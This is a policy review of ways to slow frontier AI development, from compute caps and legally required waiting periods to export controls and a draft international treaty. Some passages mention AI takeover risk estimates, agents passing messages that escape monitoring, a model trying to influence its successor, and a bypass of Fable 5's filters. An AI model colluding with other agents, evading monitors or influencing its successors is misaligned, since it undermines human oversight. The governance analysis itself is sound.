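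elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a waiting period from a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed level of capability from AI research. They also separate rules that apply only inside the company from rules that keep the new model from customers as well. They slightly prefer a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, a measure that usually needs a law, but think that the best policy would combine the two. The cap would slow research at once, and the waiting period would do more later on.

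### What each measure might gain

Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project's model predicts for each measure. In the table, full automation of AI research means that an AI does this research as well as the best humans.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
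| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and about 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

These are medians of wide distributions, for a process nobody has yet observed. The figures for the longest waiting period assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Even if the true figure for the pretraining delay were several times higher, it would still be lower than the figure for a 14-day waiting period that developers kept up. This is mainly because the waiting period applies to every new model, while Anthropic postponed only one run.

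Häggström found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to 84 days at most. The real delay should be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the older model during each wait and lose only the extra progress that the new one would have made possible.

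The same reasoning explains why postponing a single training run gains so little. During the delay, researchers keep improving algorithms, cleaning data and refining existing models. Pretraining that starts in January will use everything they have learned since November, so the resulting model should be better than one started in November. Anthropic mostly loses the use of a new model for a few weeks. In a footnote that Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes from a TechCrunch report, Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research has not paused and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The AI Futures Project's model implies that about 40 of the 42 days will be made up. The two claims are compatible because Amodei is talking about the date of Anthropic's next model, while the forecasters are talking about when dangerous capabilities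 will arrive.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that developers could build a superhuman AI researcher without more pretraining. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough to reach that level through post-training alone, meaning the later stages that teach a model to carry out tasks. The AI researcher could then find other ways to build better models.

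### Limits that developers would share

Larsen and colleagues were responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a coordinated limit. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next fragments of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

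exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. The simplest version of the proposal is that, for at least a few months, nobody trains a model with a lower perplexity than today's best.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and leaves out progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Pachocki also does not say who would judge. The limit would also create an overhang of unused algorithms, which others could steal in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still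 support the proposal because it would gain some time and establish a standard that developers could improve, though they would prefer it to restrict algorithmic progress too.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause certain research, and that other developers should hear about it and pause related work. They would analyse the problem, take precautions, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. Because its rivals pause too, a company that honestly reports a danger doesn't fall behind. In the purely voluntary version, though, only public pressure makes the rivals pause.

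### Competition, antitrust law and investors

Rosenbacke and colleagues sum up the problem of competition by saying that each company can slow itself but not the others. They warn that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Losing years would take a long pause, but even six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and other developers are still advancing. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin noted.

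Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices at one company push others to copy them. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei says he asks those who came because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore also draws others into the race for superintelligence, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence for Amodei's mechanism. But admitting evaluators slows a developer only a little, and a company would find it much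 harder to recruit people away from rivals by building new models more slowly than they do.

A company could also make its pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replies to a post by Scott Alexander that argues against pausing alone. In Irving's version, one developer stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If other developers do not follow, it resumes training.

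Some made-up numbers show how much the condition matters. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that the probability of things going well is 80% if a careful company like Anthropic stays in the lead, and 60% if it drops out and others carry on. Assuming the probability rises to 95% if everyone pauses, a permanent pause by the careful company is worthwhile only if it has at least a 57% chance of persuading the rest. If the company instead resumes after a failed attempt, and has lost so little ground that the probability of a good outcome is 78%, a 12% chance of persuading the others is enough. The calculation assumes that the company can resume without much damage and can tell whether its rivals have really paused. Irving admits that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies do not usually act on ambiguous evidence, which makes a conditional pause harder to agree on.

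Antitrust law becomes a problem when companies promise each other to slow down. In the United States it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. No one can be sure how a court would treat a pact made for the sake of safety, and that uncertainty alone may deter the companies' lawyers. A company that slows down without any agreement with others avoids this problem. In September Amodei called some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said that they would need government support. Partly for this reason, even executives who want voluntary limits end up asking for the government's help.

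Investors have also committed large sums. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. They conclude that the companies cannot slow down because investors are betting on speed. That goes too far, since Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A developer that pauses can still pay for its computers by selling access to existing models, but if the pause lasts long enough, customers will leave for a rival's newer models and the payments will become hard to meet. Investors can probably tolerate a delay of weeks, or a longer one that applies to every developer.

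### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who would have the authority to stop a developer if it became necessary, though they do not ask anyone to slow down. They find that the planned evaluators would not have this authority. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, and can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who can only look and publish is closer to an auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay the evaluators from a pooled fund and give them a contractual right to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size.

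They would also have each developer make a named person responsible for every important decision and publish two figures for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review with a scope fixed in advance. If build times keep falling while review times do not, the developer may be starting new models before anyone has dealt with the problems in the last ones. The figures would not show that a model is safe, because a long review can still be done badly.

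A company can publish these things without falling behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms of control, including the football referee and the stock-exchange trading halt, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This is encouraging for companies that want to go first, but a sample of mechanisms that caught on will tend to leave out lone efforts that nobody copied.

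### The lead over China

If the AI Futures Project's estimates are right, American companies could slow down for some months, but not for several years, without Chinese developers overtaking them. The project puts the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms.

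In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in months matters less than compute, and that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. As AI models do more of the research, extra compute increasingly substitutes for extra researchers, so the side with more compute can recover lost time. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. The second possibility weakens the argument considerably, because if four American companies split the US total equally, each would have only a little over twice as much compute as a united Chinese project.

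Racing may not protect the lead either. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after they built it. Slowing down while improving security could then leave the United States further ahead of China than racing would. Anthropic is using its delay partly to protect the weights of its next model, the numbers anyone would need to copy it.

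A single American company that slows down usually has to worry about its nearest American rival before China. Anthropic, for example, could fall behind OpenAI or Google long before a Chinese company caught up with the United States. If all the American developers slow down together, competition from China becomes the main constraint.

### Pacing or a pause

Amodei thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks "very small" without a pause. Lifland agrees with much of the programme that goes with this view, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But no American lead would last through the many years of slowdown Lifland thinks necessary, so Lifland believes an international agreement is probably needed as well. An immediate pause would give negotiators time and show China that the United States was serious.

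The AI Futures Project became more insistent during the autumn. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the July statement, some of its members thought that starting aggressive pacing immediately was clearly good, while others thought it neutral or only weakly good. The proposal includes an illustrative example in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation within the United States might reduce that to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. That risk would still be unacceptably high, which is why the members also look beyond domestic measures.

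Amodei is probably right that competition, antitrust law and China prevent companies from bringing about a general pause by themselves, which is why Lifland's plan relies on governments. Whether a pause would be desirable depends mostly on how long alignment will take. If another year or two of work is enough, as Amodei hopes, pacing could provide that time with fewer drawbacks than a pause. If it takes many years, American companies that merely pace themselves will reach dangerous capabilities before they know how to control them. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That promise does not specify what evidence would change the company's mind, and Anthropic has itself argued that a pause is credible only if its terms specify what triggers it.

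## Regulation and limits on computing power

A law can slow every developer in a country at once, so those who obey it don't have to fear falling behind domestic rivals. Some rules, such as a cap on research compute, would be intended to slow AI. Others slow it as a side effect of another aim, such as testing models or keeping chips from a rival state. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU's code of practice. A developer that used to release models as soon as they were ready would be delayed by about four weeks. It could avoid this delay, and still comply fully with the code, by starting its tests earlier.

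The effect of a rule also depends on which stage of the work it covers. Rules on release keep a finished model from customers, while rules on training and internal use affect the work that produces the next one. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can do harm while only its developer is using it, and that even storing its weights is dangerous if someone could steal them. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a release without also delaying development and internal use. Like Anthropic's halt to general releases, such a delay leaves the developer's researchers free to use the model. It also leaves the public knowing less about what AI can do.

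### A cap on research compute

Officials can measure compute, and only a few companies have much of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both among the reasons why compute is a practical thing to verify. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities research. It would work like this:

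1. The developer logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it took.
2. It converts different kinds of chip into a common unit and separates capabilities research from everything else. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with a random sample of the projects that it counted as something else.
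4. An outside auditor checks the figures.
5. If capabilities research is over the cap, the developer moves compute to other uses.

Their example shows how a developer's compute might be divided before and after:

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
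| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A developer with a million chips would go from using 640,000 for capabilities research to using 190,000. But because the cap is a percentage, the developer could use 640,000 again once it had about 3.4 million chips. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a ceiling that would not grow with the company, such as 10% of its compute spending at the end of 2026. Another design, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, combines a hard cap with a tax that rises as a developer approaches the cap.

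How much a cap would slow progress depends on how easily researchers can do without compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute. The cap in the table reduces *C* to 30% of its earlier level. If labour stays the same, progress continues at 58% of its earlier speed. If AI models do nearly all of the labour, and there is less compute to run them on, progress falls to about 30%. A cap should therefore become more effective as AI takes over the research.

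Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. That is far more than companies have achieved by themselves, but no government is likely to pass and enforce such a law within weeks.

Developers would also have reasons to cheat. They could leave some chips out of the log, pay another company to do the research, or describe capabilities work as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic audit could not withstand much pressure of this kind, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, a developer under a 15% cap might really be using 21%. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that nearly every other limit needs the same records, since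 a developer can do forbidden work on any compute that nobody is watching.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan questions whether compute for safety research has to come from capabilities research. In Gan's model, a developer can take it from customers instead, without changing when new capabilities arrive. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving enough compute from customers to safety research early on reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research reduced it by less than one additional percentage point. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly compute produces knowledge about safety, which nobody knows. It is still a reason to examine the table above closely, since most of the freed compute there goes to customers and only a little to safety.

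### A legally required waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it begins. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a legal version that would establish the start date. During training, a developer would regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the weights. The waiting period for that checkpoint would begin the same day. Until it ended, the developer could test the checkpoint for safety and keep training it, but could not otherwise use it internally. The law might start at 10 days and eventually require 90.

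Suppose a developer's researchers must wait 30 days after filing a checkpoint before they can use it. If the developer files one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 16 March, they can start using the first on 31 March and the second on 15 April. In the meantime they work with older models, while training continues. annawang decided not to halt training during the wait, because a halt would lead developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and would let an algorithmic overhang build up.

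This version also deals with a developer that improves its model in many small steps. The law covers a model once it is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait. An auditor could release a particular checkpoint early in an emergency, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

Another advantage, according to the AI Futures Project, is that if the rule restricts only the use of a model for AI research, customers may get the model before the developer's own researchers can use it to build the next one. Rules on release let the researchers use it first. But even a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably cause a delay of only a few months.

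### A safety test before work continues

A cap or a waiting period applies regardless of how dangerous a model is. Under a safety test, the developer must persuade auditors that its work is safe enough, and stop if it can't. In one version from the AI Futures Project, several outside organisations get the same access as an ordinary employee of the developer. Each estimates the risk that the developer's plans will cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government checks whether a weighted average of the estimates exceeds a legal maximum.

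If the maximum were 1% a month and assessors put a developer's risk at 3% because its monitoring would miss agents that pass messages to each other, the developer would have to stop using the agents, slow down or improve the monitoring. Work could continue if a better monitor brought the estimate down to 0.8%. The project gives 1% as an illustration, and the figure is alarming because three developers at that limit, with independent risks, would together have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

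Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training if a model poses an unacceptable risk. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks it would be a mistake to rely on this now, partly because tests of whether a model is safe to deploy leave out other dangers, such as the theft of algorithms by a hostile state. Westover also argues that waiting until a model fails a test could leave it too late to stop, because the controls may be weaker than expected. A late halt would also leave little time for talks with other countries, which may not believe a promise to stop later.

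Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to make judgement calls under pressure from companies and investors, and might approve dangerous work. Favouritism is also a greater risk, because a biased judgement is harder to expose than an incorrect count of chip-hours.

The best reply is in the AI Futures Project's own post from a few months earlier, which considered a well-run safety test the ideal system. A fixed cap causes most of its delay early, while models are fairly weak, although delay is more valuable later. It also doesn't reward developers for being careful. Under a safety test, a company has a reason to choose slower designs that are easier to monitor, and to withdraw a model it catches trying to influence its successor. It can also move ahead when that is safe, which gives researchers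 better tools. elifland and romeo were responding to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who also supports safety tests. He would rather block internal use than reallocate compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

Supporters and critics mainly disagree about how soon anyone could run such a test well. The evidence so far favours Westover. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some of the policies may have improved since, but assessors would need an agreed risk limit before they could enforce it. A cap would at least allow time to develop better tests, which is why Westover proposes it as a stopgap.

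### What governments can do now

The European Commission has the broadest powers over frontier models. In August 2026, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work best when a model is released, since a company that keeps a model to itself has no European sales to lose. After the agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

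California's SB 53 covers internal use, but only through a company's own policy. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish a framework for managing risk and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. The frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions like pausing development, so it is unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine is also very small for companies that spend billions on compute. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law limits how fast a company can develop AI.

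In December 2026, California legislators introduced SB 27, a bill that would cap research compute and impose a waiting period (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). It would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, but it does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, strongly support it but see a large gap in its exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold may already be better at AI research than the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow.

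This is a general problem with thresholds for training compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* explains that developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, so training compute is a poorer guide to what the model can do.

The United States has no federal law that lets the government stop a frontier model because it is dangerous. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez notes that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping an AI system, and none fully explained when it could start again.

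### The Fable takedown and the delay to GPT-5.6

The US government restricted two leading models that same month anyway. Perez gives the fullest account of the first case. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which was the same model as Mythos 5 but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

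Officials cited a demonstrated way around the filters but published no specific finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It then trained a new filter to block the method. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

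Axios' *Scoop* (2026) confirms that the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users essentially forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

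Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. The government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI agreed the next day, and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that the government would have to approve each customer. About 20 organisations got access. OpenAI delayed the general release until 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

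A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, but Fable was still off the market when the request arrived, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might harm the company.

Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and most customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Neither measure stopped any training. The order against Anthropic may have slowed its research slightly, because foreign employees lost access to its best models. OpenAI's staff could presumably keep using theirs. These cases are better evidence of how quickly a government can act than of how much it can slow AI. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

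### Chip export controls

Export controls on chips have slowed some developers for much longer. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could get around this without smuggling anything, by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

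The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The delay in capabilities may be shorter, since a model released after a year will probably improve more than one released after six months. Still, few other measures could plausibly slow a frontier developer by months at a time.

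Chinese companies have two main substitutes. One is domestic chips, but there are not enough of them. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. In December, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Serving customers is easier than training a frontier model, but using Huawei chips for it leaves more of DeepSeek's other chips free for research.

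The other substitute is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (2026) quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a limit on American models would slow China too.

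Export controls slow the countries that are behind, but the first dangerous model will probably come from the leader, so the controls may not delay it at all. They might even hasten it if chips that Chinese companies cannot buy go to American developers instead. The controls mainly lengthen the American lead, which Parrack thinks is large enough in compute for the United States to slow down safely. But a longer lead delays dangerous AI only if American developers use it to slow down.

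The controls may also make the race worse. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and they make American proposals for joint restraint look like an attempt to stay ahead. But relaxing them is one of the few things the United States could offer in return for limits on Chinese AI. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. That could work if China's government believes slowing down serves its own interests, but it will be hard to persuade it of that while the United States is trying to cut off China's compute.

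### Whom the rules bind, and how soon

Within one country, the common objection that rules restrain only careful companies is a better argument against voluntary limits than against laws, which apply to careless companies too. A company willing to cheat would still gain from weak enforcement. SB 27 would not require independent checks of developers' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began. Lifland and colleagues also worry that frontier developers could pass research to start-ups, which would be allowed to use the newest models immediately, and then get the results back.

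Whether rules favour large companies depends on their design. A safety test has fixed costs, which take up more of a small company's budget. A 19% cap sets the same limit for everyone, but a developer with a million chips could use 190,000 for capabilities research, while one with 200,000 could use only 38,000. The smaller company would not fall further behind in relative terms, though it might find it harder to catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. Legislators usually protect small companies by exempting them, as SB 27 does, which makes outsourcing research to them attractive.

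The objection that rules will come too late is the hardest to answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks a superhuman AI researcher is as likely as not to exist by May 2027, one month after SB 27 would take effect, and legislators rarely act even that fast. Some people would rather act only when necessary. IFP, a think tank, would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and encourage developers to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. This avoids giving up the benefits of AI too early, but it works only if officials have rules and auditors ready before developers reach a threshold.

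The simplest measure, which the AI Futures Project suggests, is for a government to order developers to use all their compute to serve customers. This would need very little preparation and would halt frontier training until officials had a better measure. In the United States, the main obstacle is that Congress has not given anyone clear authority to issue such an order. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI soon in any case, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has developed a good one. They already have one such flawed method in the order against Fable, which relied on evidence the government never published.

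## Agreements between states

In an international slowdown, two or more states each limit frontier AI development at home on the understanding that the others will do the same. National laws do not bind developers abroad, so the time a slowdown can gain depends on which states take part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

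Agreements between states can be more or less formal. With a shared norm, governments agree only on how a responsible state behaves. With parallel national rules, each state passes its own limits and watches whether the others keep theirs. A treaty can make the limits binding and provide for verification.

### Coordination without a central enforcer

Grace thinks people exaggerate how much formal structure coordination needs. No treaty forbids eating sand, for example, but almost everyone avoids it because they see it would do them no good.

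This applies to AI only in part. A government that thought superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens would refrain from building it even without inspectors, as in the version of Grace's game where disaster is nearly certain. But governments disagree about the danger, and building AI looks far more rewarding than eating sand. One government that underrates the risk of AI could also endanger everyone, whereas someone who eats sand harms only themselves.

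Parallel rules have sometimes worked between rivals. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. These cuts involved no treaty or inspections. But by then neither side had much use for those weapons, and both kept thousands of long-range ones in case the other cheated. A state that gave up a lead in AI might have less protection if its rival cheated.

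*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. That is probably right for a slowdown lasting years, but the United States may have enough of a lead to slow down alone for a few months without falling behind.

### How a treaty would work

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty is accordingly strict. Lifland names it as one of two possible models for a deal with China.

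Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use and tips from insiders. They would have to find existing chips and track new ones, because a secret project depends on the number of hidden chips, however small their share of the world's stock. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

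The treaty would then limit training by the number of arithmetic operations:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of a model that already exists could use at most 10^23.

Developers could not legally repeat even the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The limit on clusters makes the limit on training harder to break, because sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

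Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make a looser proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling, which they would adjust whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. They also want to build the limits into the chips, for instance with a cap on operations or a licence that a chip needs to run. They compare the system to taxation, in which a government writes the rules, withholds some tax in advance and audits people afterwards. They took most of their mechanisms from MIRI researchers, so their agreement with the treaty's general approach is not independent support for it.

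Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which the treaty would mostly allow. They would need continuous physical access until chips with tamper-resistant monitoring became available. If states did not trust the monitoring, Barnett notes, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then also lose the use of existing models.

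Limits on hardware alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If those improvements carry over to small clusters, the 16 chips that need four years today could do an equivalent job in about 16 months a year from now, and in about eight weeks after three years. Barnett cites estimates of up to a sixtyfold fall per year, which would cut the time to under a month after one year. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the Transformer, which alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

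The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or undermines the monitoring. Work on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had broken the ban. This part of the plan looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because tracking researchers reveals less as AI models do more of the research.

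An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and adjusts the thresholds. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues model these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. But a two-member council that acts by consensus could not overrule a member suspected of violations. The United States and China would therefore have to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, whose work the agreement would protect.

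The parties would treat unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. They would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If these measures failed, the parties could disrupt the project directly. Some other plans rely on the threat of direct disruption from the start.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the technology for each of these tasks. Some of their grades are:

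| Task | No technological hurdle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Monitoring their use | Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches | Chips that can run models but not train them | Limits built into chips or software |
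| Limiting research | Tracking key researchers | Defining the banned research, monitoring researchers' work | |
| Finding violations | Whistleblower channels, espionage | Auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |

The grades cover only technology. Tracking researchers gets the top grade, for example, although many democracies would find it hard to accept. Still, governments could start with the measures in the first column while engineers worked on the rest.

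The treaty has no end date and could last for decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, experts agreed on which methods work, and the world had strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. *A Narrow Path*, one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues compare, would ban superintelligence for two decades.

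Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler agreement to stop making new AI chips. Only dozens of factories make these chips, and rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had shut. They think such a freeze might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. But in 2025 they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years, so each year of waiting makes the freeze less useful. A freeze would also do little to stop AI models from improving algorithms on chips developers already have.

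### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, also at MIRI, asks which developments would cost governments the ability to restrain AI if they later decided to. The paper lists fifteen, in four groups:

- Governments lose control of the hardware, because chips spread too widely, too many factories can make them, or developers learn to defeat the monitoring.
- Training limits stop working, because algorithms improve or developers learn to train one model across many small clusters.
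- Somebody trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Restraint becomes politically impossible, because economies depend on AI, companies lobby against limits, or rival powers refuse inspections or go to war.

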